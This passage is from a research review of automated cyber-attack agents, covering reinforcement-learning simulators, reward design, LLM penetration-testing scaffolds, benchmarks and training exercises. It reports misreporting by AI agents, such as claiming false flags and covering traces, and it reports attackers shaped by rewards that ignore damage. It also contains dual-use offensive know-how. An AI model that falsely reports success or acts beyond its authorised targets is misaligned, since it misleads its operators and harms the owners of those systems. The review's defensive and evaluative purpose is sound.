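| Frame-stacking | The last few observations | 4 million | Scanned a little and tried exploits in order |
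| Augmented observations | A running record of everything found | 1 million | Scanned, then chose a matching exploit |
| LSTM (a neural network with memory) | A learned summary of the past | 4 million | Scanned, but needed almost twice as many steps as the best methods |
| Transformer-XL | Earlier observations, weighted by relevance | 2 million | Skipped scanning and tried every exploit |

The simplest form of memory, a running record, worked best. This may be partly because nothing the agent discovers in this simulator later becomes false. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that an old entry could mislead the agent on a network where machines shut down and firewall rules change.

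The running record and Transformer-XL agents behaved very differently but finished in a similar number of steps, about 15 to 20. A rough calculation suggests this is because brute force is about as quick as scanning when there are few exploits to try. With two operating systems and two services, an agent has only four exploits to choose from on each machine. If exactly one works, trying them in order takes 2.5 attempts on average and costs 7.5. Scanning twice and then using the right exploit takes three steps and costs 5. Brute force is therefore slightly faster, and its extra cost of 2.5 is small compared with a reward of 100. With 50 exploits, brute force would take about 25 attempts and cost over 75.

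*NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026), a much faster successor to NASim, uses the same penalties for scans and exploits to discourage brute force. The earlier result suggests that the difference between these penalties is not always enough. It also shows why a crude attacker can look as capable as a careful one when they are judged by the number of steps taken or machines captured.

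### How the reward shapes conduct

An agent learns to pursue only what its reward measures. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes the objective of an attacker in CyberBattleSim as R = Σ r(v), where the sum covers every captured machine v and r(v) is that machine's value. A workstation might be worth 10 and the server that manages a company's accounts 100.

The designer's formula includes no penalty for noise or damage, so the agent can cause harm without being hostile. Suppose it can capture a machine either quietly or by a method that crashes a service other people need. Both methods earn r(v), so the agent has no reason to prefer the quiet one. If the quiet one takes longer, the agent will learn to avoid it because of the discount factor or the cost of each action.

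Designers can discourage an agent from getting caught by penalizing detection. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), the attacker receives −1 for every action, −50 for an action that defenders detect and +100 for reaching the goal. Suppose a loud route takes two actions, one of which has a 50 percent chance of detection, and a quiet route takes eight actions with no chance of detection. Without the detection penalty, the loud route earns 98 and the quiet one 92. With the penalty, the loud route earns only 73 on average, so the agent learns to take the quiet one.

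However, a penalty only discourages an action. If the only route takes two actions and defenders are certain to detect one of them, the attack still earns 48, which is better than doing nothing. This reward also does not penalize damage, so it could produce a stealthy attacker that disrupts systems freely as long as nobody notices.

In other cases, damage is part of the goal. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes CybORG's scoring, in which the attacker gains the points the defender loses. On each turn, the defender loses 0.1 points for every ordinary machine the attacker fully controls and 1 point for every server. The defender loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the main operational server.

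Researchers can train attackers with different styles by varying the rewards. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes an aggressive attacker that tries to do as much damage as possible in a short time and is likely to be detected. A stealthy version advances gradually and tries to keep its access for longer. This variety is useful for testing defences, but the quality of each style depends on the reward values used to train it.

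### What has a trained attacker learned?

An agent can earn a high reward while behaving strangely, so Goel and colleagues studied how an attacker's choices develop during training. They used CyberBattleSim networks of 12 to 500 machines. One concern was that an agent might collect reward by repeating trivial actions, such as checking that a machine is online, without getting any further into the network.

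Goel and colleagues averaged each action's Q-scores across all the states the agent had visited. Early in training the averages were similar, but later one action stood out. On the networks of 22 and 100 machines, that action was extracting stored passwords. On the 500-machine network, it was checking which operating system a machine used, which they interpret as a strategy of exploring large networks before attacking them.

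That interpretation is doubtful. The average does not show when the agent used each action, and the agent trained for the same 40 episodes of 400 steps on every network. An agent that had made little progress through a 500-machine network would also favour actions from the early stages of an attack.

Their evidence about failed training is more useful. They trained a PPO agent on the 500-machine network and measured its entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its choices over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell almost to zero between episodes 19 and 25, while the reward was still improving. The reward collapsed only afterwards, so a developer watching entropy would have had an early warning. But this was one method on one network, and the order of events does not prove that the loss of variety caused the collapse.

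### Fixed action lists

Most of these agents use a neural network with one output for each action on each machine. In *NASimJax*, an agent needs 256 outputs for a network of 16 machines and 640 for a network of 40. Adding a machine or an exploit changes the number of outputs, so the designer usually has to alter the neural network and train it again.

Simon, Libin and Mees partly solved this problem by filling unused places on the list with actions that do nothing. One agent could then handle any network of 5 to 8 machines, but not one of 9. *NASimJax* hides actions that cannot work, including attacks on undiscovered machines and exploits that do not fit the target's software. This speeds up learning, although on a real network an agent would need to run a scan before it could rule out such exploits.

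Schwartz and Kurniawati proposed splitting the decision between two agents, much as Sarraute and colleagues split their POMDPs. One agent would choose a machine and the other would choose an exploit, so a new exploit would add one option instead of one per machine. Another solution is to describe each available action with a short set of numbers and have the neural network score each description, so the list of actions can grow or shrink. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) includes an agent that uses 12 numbers per action, such as how many services it has found on the target. None of these methods lets an agent invent a type of action that its designer left out.

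### Defenders that do not adapt

An attacker that trains on an undefended network may learn a routine that works only because nobody responds. NASim has no defender. CyberBattleSim has one that can reinstall machines, but *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) points out that this defender cannot learn. The paper adds a trainable defender in an extension called MARLon, where both sides can learn at the same time.

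Training against a defender that also learns gives the attacker a more demanding opponent, but two agents that practise only against each other may learn to beat only one style of play. A convincing test would pit the trained attacker against defenders it had not faced before. A detection penalty, as in *Catch Me If You Can*, is a simpler substitute, but the attacker cannot learn from it what to do after a defender has cut off its access.

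### Unfamiliar networks

Poor performance on new networks is probably the most serious of these weaknesses, because an agent that must first train on its target is of little use to an attacker or a tester. Simon, Libin and Mees trained one set of agents on four fixed networks and another on networks that changed every episode. The first set earned an average reward of 195 on the four familiar networks but failed badly on 100 new ones. The second earned 167 on both familiar and new networks. The researchers conclude that the first set had memorised sequences of observations and actions.

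Varied training helps, but agents can also learn patterns specific to the program that generates the networks. Nearly all the methods in the evaluation scored highest on networks of seven machines. The researchers suspect this was because the generator always put the seventh machine in a predictable place.

A trained agent can fail when only the network's addresses change. Lukáš and colleagues trained agents to find data in a simulated company network and copy it out. They used five versions of the network that differed only in the machines' addresses, then tested the agents on a sixth. Agents that relied on specific addresses did much worse on the new version, although the same attack would still have worked.

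The researchers tested two remedies. One agent replaced addresses with descriptions, such as "a host with a certain port open", and handled the change much better. Others used meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly. They recovered part of their performance after a few practice episodes on the new network, but an attacker on a real network may not get to practise.

Larger networks remain difficult even with far more training. *NASimJax* trained agents for a billion steps on networks of 40 machines, which was possible because its simulator can run up to 4 million steps per second. PPO solved only about 15 percent of the test networks and a newer form of Q-learning about 37 percent, even though the test networks were generated with the same settings as the training networks.

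The agents' success depended heavily on which networks they trained on. On networks of 26 and 40 machines, agents did best after training on sparsely connected networks, even when the test networks were denser. The developers attribute this to sparse networks having fewer reachable machines, which lets the agent master short attacks before it has to attempt long ones. Replaying networks on which the agent still had a lot to learn also helped. After training on the densest 26-machine networks, agents with an LSTM solved about 19 percent of tests if every training network was new and random, but over 90 percent with replay. On 40 machines, one replay method reached about 72 percent. These tests varied only how densely the parts of the network were connected, so they do not show how the agents would handle new kinds of software.

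In Lukáš and colleagues' comparison, prompted language models, which had learned about networks from text, succeeded most often on the new addresses. They needed more computing power for each decision and sometimes got stuck repeating actions or proposed invalid ones. *Pentest-R1* (2025) combines the two approaches by using reinforcement learning to train a language model for penetration testing, first on records of expert attacks and then in an interactive environment.

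## How does a language model choose an attacker's next step?

A language model reads the results of earlier steps as text and writes the next action as text, often as a command or a short program. Unlike planners and learned policies, it doesn't choose from a list of actions written in advance, so an agent that uses one can attempt things its designer never described. The agent can also write commands that fail, lose track of what it has found, or report a success that never happened.

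### Writing actions instead of selecting them

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

Suppose a scan returns the name and version of a web program. A planner can use this information only if someone has written an action that mentions the program, and a reinforcement learning agent can use it only if its observations have a place for it. The program may have appeared in a language model's training text, in which case the model can connect the name with a known flaw and write a test for it. The model needs no practice on the target network, which helps to explain why language models handled unfamiliar addresses best in Lukáš and colleagues' comparison.

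Unlike a POMDP agent, a language model agent has no explicit estimate of its uncertainty. A POMDP agent stores a probability for every configuration and lowers some of them after an exploit fails. A language model only has the words "the exploit failed" in its context, and they may or may not make it less likely to try a related exploit. Nobody can look up the probability it assigns to success.

### The loop and its memory

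Most language-model agents repeat the same steps:

1. The scaffold assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model will receive. It contains the goal, the limits set by the person in charge, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a proposed action, usually after some text that reasons about the situation.
3. The scaffold passes the action to a tool and collects the output.
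4. The scaffold adds the output to the record, and shortens or summarises the record if it has grown too long.

The model does not change during an attack, so it can't use earlier results that are missing from its context. But keeping everything in the context is expensive. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed attack that ran 108 commands and ended with a context of 54,000 tokens, or about 500 per command. If the model processes the whole record again at each step, it processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 108), or about 2.9 million tokens, in total. Doubling the length of an attack therefore roughly quadruples the text to process, although model providers often charge less for repeated text.

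Long contexts also make models less accurate. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell from 94 percent to 78 percent when the context was 60 percent full, and to 61 percent when it was 80 percent full. Summarizing the context saves space but might leave out a password that the agent needs 40 steps later.

### How these agents fail

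Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed attacks by five systems and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot something it had found | 18% |
| Committed too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Explored too long or too little | 12% |
| Completed single stages but could not connect them | 12% |

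Better tools and documentation mostly fix the failures in the top two rows. The others occurred even when the agent had used the right tools successfully. The mix of failures depends on the length of the attack. Better tooling resolved 68 percent of failures on web tasks that take one to three steps, but 79 percent of failures persisted despite it on a Windows network where an attack takes five to ten steps.

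Singer and colleagues found similar problems in attacks on networks of many machines. They studied the best existing system with several models. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90 percent of the tasks it attempted were irrelevant to a successful attack, and it carried out 6 to 41 percent incorrectly. Another system often tried to erase traces of its activity from the attacker's own machine.

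Agents also sometimes report success when they have failed. Many tests hide a secret string, called a flag, that an agent can obtain only by breaking in. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, tested 13 open-source systems and found that eight reported an incorrect flag at least once, for example by mistaking some encoded text for the real one. Switching to stronger models did not eliminate these errors. A test program can check a flag automatically, but a real company network has no flag to check, so an agent might stop early and leave its owner with a false finding.

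### The same model in different scaffolds

A fair test of scaffolds puts the same model into several of them. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) did this in *Baselines Before Architecture*, running GPT-5 in three general coding agents, none designed for security work. They ran each agent twice on a public set of 104 small web applications made by XBOW, each with one hidden flag. All three agents had a spending limit of 75 cents per application.

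| Scaffold | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 |

Much of the difference seems to come from persistence. OpenCode and Pi stopped exploring earlier on many failed attempts, while Codex got further but cost more than twice as much per pass. Codex may also suit an OpenAI model better because OpenAI makes both. Adding detailed security instructions to Codex made it more expensive and lowered its scores.

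Adding components to an agent can also make it perform worse. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge base, a searchable store of attack information, from six systems. Three of them improved significantly, one from 42 points to 57, because the knowledge base had often misled the agent with information that did not fit the target.

An agent's success can depend on both its model and its scaffold. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, outperformed earlier penetration testing systems when it ran the Sonnet 4.5 model. When they replaced either the model or the Claude Code scaffold, the agent could no longer pinpoint an exploitable weakness on any target.

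### Measuring whether a path is worth pursuing

Deng and colleagues blame early commitment and forgotten findings on one missing ability: the agents cannot tell how difficult a task is while they are working on it. One agent made 47 failed attempts to crack a password and never considered another way in. Their own system, PentestGPT v2, keeps a tree of possible attack paths outside the model and gives each path a difficulty score:

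D = 0.3 H + 0.3 (1 − E) + 0.2 C + 0.2 (1 − S)

H is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled between 0 and 1 across the current paths. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context used, and S is the success rate on this path so far. If a path's score is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information, and if it is below 0.3, the agent attacks. Between those values, the language model decides. The system abandons a path whose score stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

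For example, a path with H = 0.8, E = 0.3, C = 0.5 and S = 0.2 scores 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.71, so the agent keeps exploring. If it then finds a working password, E might rise to 1, H fall to 0.2 and S rise to 0.6. The score would drop to 0.24, and the agent would attack.

The researchers added the parts of their system one at a time, using GPT-5.2:

| Version | Web tasks solved | Machines fully controlled (of 13) | Windows network (of 5 machines) |
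|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty scores and tree | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With separate memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools alone did not improve results on the Windows network, which supports the idea that long attacks fail for different reasons from short ones. But a difference of one machine out of five is weak evidence. The score also cannot distinguish a hopeless path from an unfamiliar one. The full system failed to take over one of the 13 machines, where it gave up on the correct service after three attempts because no documentation existed for it.

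### A planner that directs a language model

Wang and colleagues' system, CheckMate, returns to classical planning. They had watched Claude Code search for an exploit, abandon it and start on something unrelated. In one session it scanned every port (a numbered entry point for network traffic) on a machine, and in another only the common ones. CheckMate is meant to fix this incoherence, as well as repeated work and faulty commands.

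A planner keeps a list of known facts and works out which actions are currently possible. The language model picks one and carries it out using a prepared template, in which the planner fills in details such as the target's address. Software or a language model then translates the output into new facts, and the planner updates its list. An action's effects therefore don't have to be specified in advance, as classical planning normally requires, and can be left unknown until the agent has tried it.

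On 120 vulnerable applications, CheckMate gained an interactive session on the target in 88 percent of attempts, and its success rate was more than 20 percent above Claude Code's. On 20 tasks that both could complete, it averaged about 8 minutes and $0.68 per task, less than half Claude Code's time and cost. It was also more consistent than Claude Code, which failed at least once on about a quarter of the tasks when each was repeated three times.

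The comparison is good evidence that a planner can help, because its baseline was a strong general agent. However, each target was a single application, so the test provides little evidence about movement through a network. If the language model misreads an output, a false fact enters the plan, and every later step may rely on it. Someone also still has to define the actions, which is the task that led Caldera's developers to give up planning.

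### Incalmo and abstract actions

Singer and colleagues built Incalmo, which takes a different approach to wrong commands and overloaded contexts. The model chooses among five abstract tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. It writes short programs that combine these tasks, and conventional software carries them out. A database stores what the agent has learned, and an attack graph shows possible routes. The model queries both as needed, so their contents do not fill its context.

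The researchers built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and counted a network as a success if a system reached at least one important machine or data set in at least one of five attempts. When both used Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks and the best existing system on 3. But Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on only 28 networks, and obtained every important asset on only 9.

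The improvement depended on the abstract tasks. In tests on ten of the networks, none of ten language models succeeded on any network without these tasks, even though they could still use the database, the attack graph and 19 more detailed actions. Without direct access to the database and graph, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. When a language model carried out the five tasks in place of the conventional software, it failed on all three networks tested.

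Much of the attacking skill was therefore in software that people had written. Anthropic, whose employee Keane Lucas is one of Incalmo's developers, acknowledges that some of this software was built with these test networks in mind. Singer told the news site Cybersecurity Dive, in an email quoted by CIO Dive, that it was unclear how well Incalmo would work on other networks. On the three networks where it failed, the model did not take into account that a scan from inside a network can reveal machines hidden from outside. All the attacks used known flaws, and nobody defended the networks.

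### Combining language models with reinforcement learning

A language model can also set the strategy while a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the individual actions. This division is meant to keep the agent from repeating a plan that a defender has already blocked. A university thesis tested the idea in the CybORG simulator. Against a defender that took precautions in advance, the combined agent succeeded in half of its 30 attempts, while the scripted agents and the language model alone never succeeded. The thesis attributes the success to a routine that detects lost access and requests a new goal. A designer could add such a routine to other agents, so the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning itself helps.

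In a 2026 student project, a small open model with 9 billion parameters learned by attacking four machines while a second agent learned to defend them. A trained policy picked the machine and the tool, and the language model wrote the command. The aim was to get working commands from an inexpensive model. The trained attacker stole passwords in 71 percent of episodes, compared with 5 percent before training, but gained full control of a machine only once. At first, rewarding valid commands led the attacker to repeat harmless scans. Because the project used a single training run, it shows only that the method can work.

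### Do stronger models make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary?

Many scaffolds were designed to compensate for the weaknesses of older models, such as short contexts and poor knowledge of security tools. As models improve, this help should matter less. Dhakal and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They kept Codex unchanged and replaced only the model:

| Model in plain Codex | Average solved | Specialised system with the same model |
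|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85% (PentestGPT v2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | Not tested |

The newest of the three models in a plain scaffold beat both specialised systems. With the same model, the specialised systems had a smaller advantage than their developers' comparisons suggest. PentestGPT v2's 85 percent was the best of three runs, and its average of 83 percent reduces its lead to about 3 points. Its basic version had solved only 54 percent with GPT-5.2, far below plain Codex. A good general coding agent could therefore probably have achieved most of the improvement that Deng and colleagues measured on web tasks. The comparison is rough, since the two teams used different budgets and Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the applications.

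Peng and colleagues also found that two coding agents with simple instructions beat most of the 13 specialised systems. Anthropic tested its models on larger networks. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's report that Sonnet 4.5 could complete attacks on a minority of these networks with ordinary tools, without Incalmo, the special toolkit that earlier models needed. Anthropic found that in one of these attacks, Sonnet 3.5 gave up during reconnaissance when it had only ordinary tools, but broke in with Incalmo because the toolkit handled the vulnerability for it. Sonnet 4.5 identified the vulnerable program by itself.

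The broader claim that scaffolds are converging has less support. Deng and colleagues report that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 shrank the relative gap between five older systems from 44 percent to 22.5 percent. In percentage points, the gap fell only from 12 to 9, and four of the systems were still 11 points apart with GPT-5.2.

The evidence also comes mainly from short web tasks. CheckMate beat a strong plain agent by keeping the plan outside the model, and PentestGPT v2 gained most on the Windows network, where no one ran plain Codex for comparison. Even GPT-5.5 had trouble recognising when to stop. Its failed attempts cost $3.47 on average, eight times as much as its successful ones. Stronger models have probably made scaffolds that supply knowledge or correct commands less useful. Scaffolds that store findings, abandon dead ends and check claims of success still seem worthwhile, but their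 advantage needs retesting with each new generation of models.

### How researchers test these agents

In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 16 papers on 15 prototypes. Only two of the papers, one on an early version of Incalmo and one by Happe and Cito themselves, tested attacks across a network. The rest targeted single machines. Many tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, which include puzzles such as code-breaking that penetration testers rarely face. None of the tests included an active defender.

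The review also criticises how researchers measured success. Only six prototypes came with a record of intermediate steps, so most papers could not show how far a failed attack had progressed. Five papers used the original PentestGPT as a baseline, but a person has to operate it, so the result depends partly on the operator. Some tests were too poorly documented to repeat. Solutions to public tests may end up in a model's training data, so Happe and Cito recommend randomising names and passwords to make memorised answers less useful.

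They found that papers ran an average of 4.3 attempts per model, and they recommend at least five. Five is still few, because an agent that succeeds 55 percent of the time will succeed on all five attempts in about 5 percent of such tests. Totals can also hide variation between runs. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 applications on each of two passes, but only 59 applications were solved both times. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) addresses this problem with 400 attacks on a decoy machine whose flaws are known and never change.

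### Predictability, coverage and audit

| | Planner | Learned policy | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its choices in the same situation | Yes, unless it uses random samples | Yes, if it always takes the top-scoring action | Often not |
| Possible actions | Those in its model | Those on its list | Any it can write |
| What an auditor can inspect | The conditions and effects of each step | Scores without reasons | Commands, results and written reasons |

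A language model covers the widest range of actions but isn't guaranteed to try the obvious ones. A planner can search every action in its model, so its failure shows that no attack exists within that model. A language model's failure doesn't show this, because another run may succeed.

The log of commands and results is more reliable evidence of what happened than the model's written reasons, which come from the same process that produces false flags.

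A fixed action list also limits the harm an agent can do. An agent that can write any command can direct it at any machine within reach, so its scope depends on which commands the scaffold blocks and which connections the network allows. Abstract tasks make such checks easier. In a system like Incalmo, a designer could have the software check each task's target against a list of authorised machines before sending anything.

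## What are attacker agents used for in training and security testing?

In closed environments, people mainly use attacker agents to practise defending networks, to test networks and to train automated defenders. Testers mostly want an agent that finds every way in, whereas instructors want one whose attacks they can repeat, adjust and explain, even if that makes it less effective.

### Agents modelled on human attackers

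Realistic exercises take a lot of labour. A large one, such as the annual Locked Shields hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre, can involve about a hundred attackers who each spend weeks on it, according to Holm and Helgeson's *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*.

Without such a team, trainees often face only a fixed set of attacks. In *Modeling and Integrating Cognitive Agents Within the Emerging Cyber Domain*, Jones, O'Grady and colleagues (2015) compare this to training fighter pilots against opponents who can fire their weapons but have no tactics. With funding from the US Navy's research office, they built "cognitive agents" that imitate how human attackers and defenders reason.

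The developers worked through scenarios with security experts to learn what the experts noticed and did at each decision point. They wrote this knowledge into Soar, a software framework for modelling human thought. An instructor gives the attacker agent a broad goal, such as disrupting operations. The agent looks for smaller goals that would help, such as gaining a presence on a machine, and for actions that could achieve them. It repeats this search as the network changes, so nobody has to set the order of its actions in advance.

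The agent can also learn during an attack. In one example, it flooded a service with traffic to disable it, and the defenders blocked the addresses the traffic came from. The block disrupted the connection to the service, which was another of the agent's goals, so the agent learned that flooding could serve that goal too. Instructors can update the agent's list of attacks without a programmer.

The agents are meant to be realistic rather than optimal. Jones and colleagues wanted an instructor to be able to follow an agent's reasoning and suggest changes, and did not think it mattered much whether the agent could pass for human. Earlier research had found that agents designed to be unrealistic sometimes did better than realistic ones in tests of whether they seemed human. Copying human errors and biases would also make an agent more lifelike without making it a better training opponent.

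The team connected the agents to a working cyber range in Michigan but reported no trial with trainees. The first agents used fairly simple logic and did not yet include thorough knowledge of how to break into computers.

### Execution plans in Norwegian exercises

Yamin and Katt, in *Use of Cyber Attack and defense agents in Cyber Ranges*, give the exercise designer more control. The designer writes an "execution plan", a tree with three levels:

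- The top level divides a goal into smaller goals. The agent may need to achieve all of them or just one.
- The middle level asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent knows the target's address and can reach it.
- The bottom level contains the commands that carry out each action.

A plan is *fulfilled* if its commands work and *impractical* if one fails. It is *not fulfilled* if the agent lacks the knowledge or resources to reach a command. Before an exercise, the designer can translate the plan into a logic program that checks whether the agent can reach its goal and identifies missing information. The designer can also include deliberate mistakes to make the attacker more realistic.

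Yamin and Katt tested an attack agent at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, where 84 students in 17 groups investigated break-ins on copies of an 11-machine network. The agent attacked two of the copies and people attacked the rest. On each of its two copies, the agent had to take over four machines, launch unsuccessful attacks on three others and leave the remaining four alone.

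The agent finished in about 10 minutes, while human teams took around 50 hours. This comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because its designers had told it which weaknesses to attack and how. The human teams had to find the weaknesses themselves and write a report.

The students who investigated the agent's attacks found all four compromised machines and all three failed attempts. They did not notice that the attacker was software, but they knew nothing about the attacker and had little reason to suspect this. Yamin and Katt acknowledge that an experienced analyst might recognise an agent by its timing. *AttackMate* (2026) describes another tool, which was designed to be realistic. In a case study, it left log entries closer to a human attacker's than standard emulation tools did.

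The Norwegian researchers also tested a defence agent, in two exercises with 22 groups of human attackers. Eleven groups broke into an unprotected machine, but only three broke into a machine with the same weaknesses that was running the agent. Those three used a weakness missing from the agent's list, and none managed to alter the file the agent was guarding. The agent seems to have made the exercise harder, as intended. It is not ready for real networks, because it may shut down a service regardless of who needs it.

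### Do trainees learn more?

Neither project measured whether people defend networks better after practising against an agent. Jones and colleagues left evaluation for later. Yamin and Katt surveyed 15 students from three teams, most of whom found the hacking phase realistic. They were less impressed by the investigation phase because they had expected the attacks to continue, but nothing happened while they worked. This suggests that students want an active opponent.

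Research on training in general offers some indirect support. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues cite a 1991 study of human performance to argue that varied practice helps people apply skills in new situations. The variety an attacker agent produces has not yet been shown to have this effect. A good experiment would randomly assign trainees to face an agent, a human red team or a recorded attack, then test them all against an attack none of them had seen.

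### Comparing automated attackers

There is better evidence on how well agents test networks. Holm and Helgeson, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, compared four automated emulators in a cyber range with 56 machines. They ran 283 six-hour tests in November and December 2024 and published the results in 2026.

They searched GitHub, a website for sharing code, for tools that could attack a network without an operator. They chose Caldera, Infection Monkey and Deep Exploit, and added Lore, which they had developed themselves. This requirement excluded PentestGPT and other language-model systems that relied on a person at the time. Each test began with control of one machine, either as an administrator or as an ordinary user. The table gives averages across all the tests:

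| Emulator | Machines discovered | Machines compromised | Serious alerts per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | 100% | 97% | 9,983 |
| Caldera | 27% | 7% | 8,604 |
| Infection Monkey | 23% | 0% | 8,736 |
| Deep Exploit | 0% | 0% | 9,718 |

Caldera compromised other machines only when it started with administrator rights over all the Windows workstations. Lore took over nearly the whole network from every starting point, usually in about three hours. It could combine many kinds of steps, such as collecting passwords on one machine and using them to reach another.

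Lore and Deep Exploit both use machine learning to rank possible actions, but Lore took over almost everything and Deep Exploit took over nothing. Holm and Helgeson conclude that Lore's hand-written rules mattered more than its machine learning, because the rules made the necessary actions available.

The results also show that a tool's features predict its performance poorly. *Red Team Redemption* (2024) compared emulators using their features and a survey of experts, and ranked Caldera among the best. Caldera also supports 54 percent of the techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue, slightly more than Lore's 49 percent.

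However, the test conditions favoured Lore. Its developers ran the tests, and they acknowledge that the network resembled ones Lore had encountered before. They used Caldera with a standard set of 162 actions and the planner its documentation recommends, but Caldera's users normally add their own actions and planners. The gap between 97 and 7 percent reflects how the tools perform without customisation, and an expert could probably get much better results from Caldera.

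Even so, a failed attack by a single automated tool is weak evidence that a network is secure. Infection Monkey compromised nothing on a network that Lore took over almost completely. The number of alerts is also an unreliable measure of danger. Deep Exploit's tests produced nearly as many alerts as Lore's, although all of its attacks failed.

### Bounty Hunter and the design of a good opponent

Bounty Hunter, the Caldera planner that Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues developed, is meant for both testing and training. It gives each action a score based on the action's own reward and the rewards it could lead to:

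f(a, d) = r(a) · gᵈ + max f(a′, d + 1)

Here r(a) is the reward for action a, d is the number of steps ahead, and g is a discount factor, normally 0.4. The last term is the highest score among the actions a′ that a makes possible. Suppose the goal is to copy a sensitive folder out of the network. Copying it has a reward of 1,000, and every other action has a reward of 1. Compressing the folder, the step before copying, scores 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401. Finding the folder, one step earlier, scores 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 × 1,000, or about 161. The agent takes the available action with the highest score, which moves it towards the goal.

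An instructor can make the attacker louder or quieter by changing a single number, w. The planner multiplies each score by the action's detectability raised to the power w. In one experiment, the agent could collect the same information by a noisy method with a detectability of 2 or a quieter one with a detectability of 1.27. Both started with a score of 401:

| Setting | Noisy method | Quiet method | Agent's choice |
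|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (easy to detect) | 802 | 509 | Noisy |
| w = −1 (stealthy) | 201 | 316 | Quiet |

The agent can also choose at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. In 1,000 attacks on a small Windows network, it produced 999 different sequences, averaging about 16 actions. When the researchers raised the reward for reaching the goal to 10,000, it produced 628 different sequences, averaging about five actions.

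These figures overstate how much the attacks varied. Reaching the goal took only four actions. One of them came in two versions, and only the first two could be swapped, so there were four basic routes. The rest of the variety came from extra actions that did not help. A trainee who learned to recognise either of the last two required actions could have caught every attack.

An instructor who wants to grade students on the same attack can give Bounty Hunter the same starting number, or seed, each time so that it repeats its random choices exactly. The attacks will still diverge if one student blocks the agent and another does not, because the agent will then have different options. A recorded attack would be the same for both students but could not respond to either, so exercise designers have to give up some repeatability to get an opponent that reacts.

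An efficient attacker can also make a poor exercise. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues note that an agent told to steal data might take a single file and stop. To prevent this, they let the user lock actions or change rewards during an attack. In the Swedish agency's own exercises, Holm and Helgeson usually target only some of the machines to focus the defending analysts' attention.

A real attacker has no reason to hold back, explain its choices or repeat an attack on request, so a designer who optimises an agent only for success has no reason to build in these features. Language-model agents, for example, behave inconsistently, which makes it hard to fairly compare students who train against them. Adding these features would not necessarily weaken an agent, since one with a fixed seed and clear reasoning could still take over a network.

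Trainees should know that agents in these tests also had an advantage. Holm and Helgeson's network had no active antivirus software. Common antivirus programs block the standard software that Bounty Hunter uses, so its users have to turn off the protection, make exceptions or write replacements that go undetected.

### Why automated defenders learn the script

Attacker agents also serve as opponents for software that defends networks. Many of these defenders train by reinforcement learning, usually in a simulator such as CybORG. If they train against only one scripted attacker, they tend to learn its particular patterns of behavior.

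Suppose a defender trains against an attacker that always moves from a workstation to a file server and then to the main operational server. The defender learns to protect the operational server as soon as it detects trouble on the workstation. It earns nothing for watching a second route that this attacker never takes, and may lose points for the wasted time. A defender that ignores the second route can therefore get the best possible training score, so training it longer against the same attacker will not teach it to watch that route.

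The winning defender in the second CAGE competition was closely tailored to its attackers, which followed fixed strategies. According to a study by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and the UK's Alan Turing Institute, the winner used separate neural networks for each of the two active attackers and considered only 36 of the 158 possible defensive actions. This was a sensible way to win the contest, but a real defender does not know in advance which attackers it will face.

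*General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) tested how well trained defenders cope with a different attacker. One defender trained against an attacker that explores the network section by section, then faced one that heads straight for its target. This defender scored −15.9 on average, where 0 would mean no losses. Another defender trained against the direct attacker and then faced the exploring one. It scored −20.8, and its results varied almost three times as much. These scores alone do not show how much the switch hurt performance, because one attacker may be harder to stop than the other.

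Training defenders against more varied attackers should help. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combined defenders that specialised in different attackers, using a controller to choose between them. The combined system did better than any single defender, but this does not show that it could handle an attacker unlike those in the contest.

Designing new attackers is difficult, so *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* used only those supplied with the contest. Language models might make this easier. *COHORT* cites a 2023 study in which language models matched or beat specially trained attackers in a simulator, without being trained for each network.

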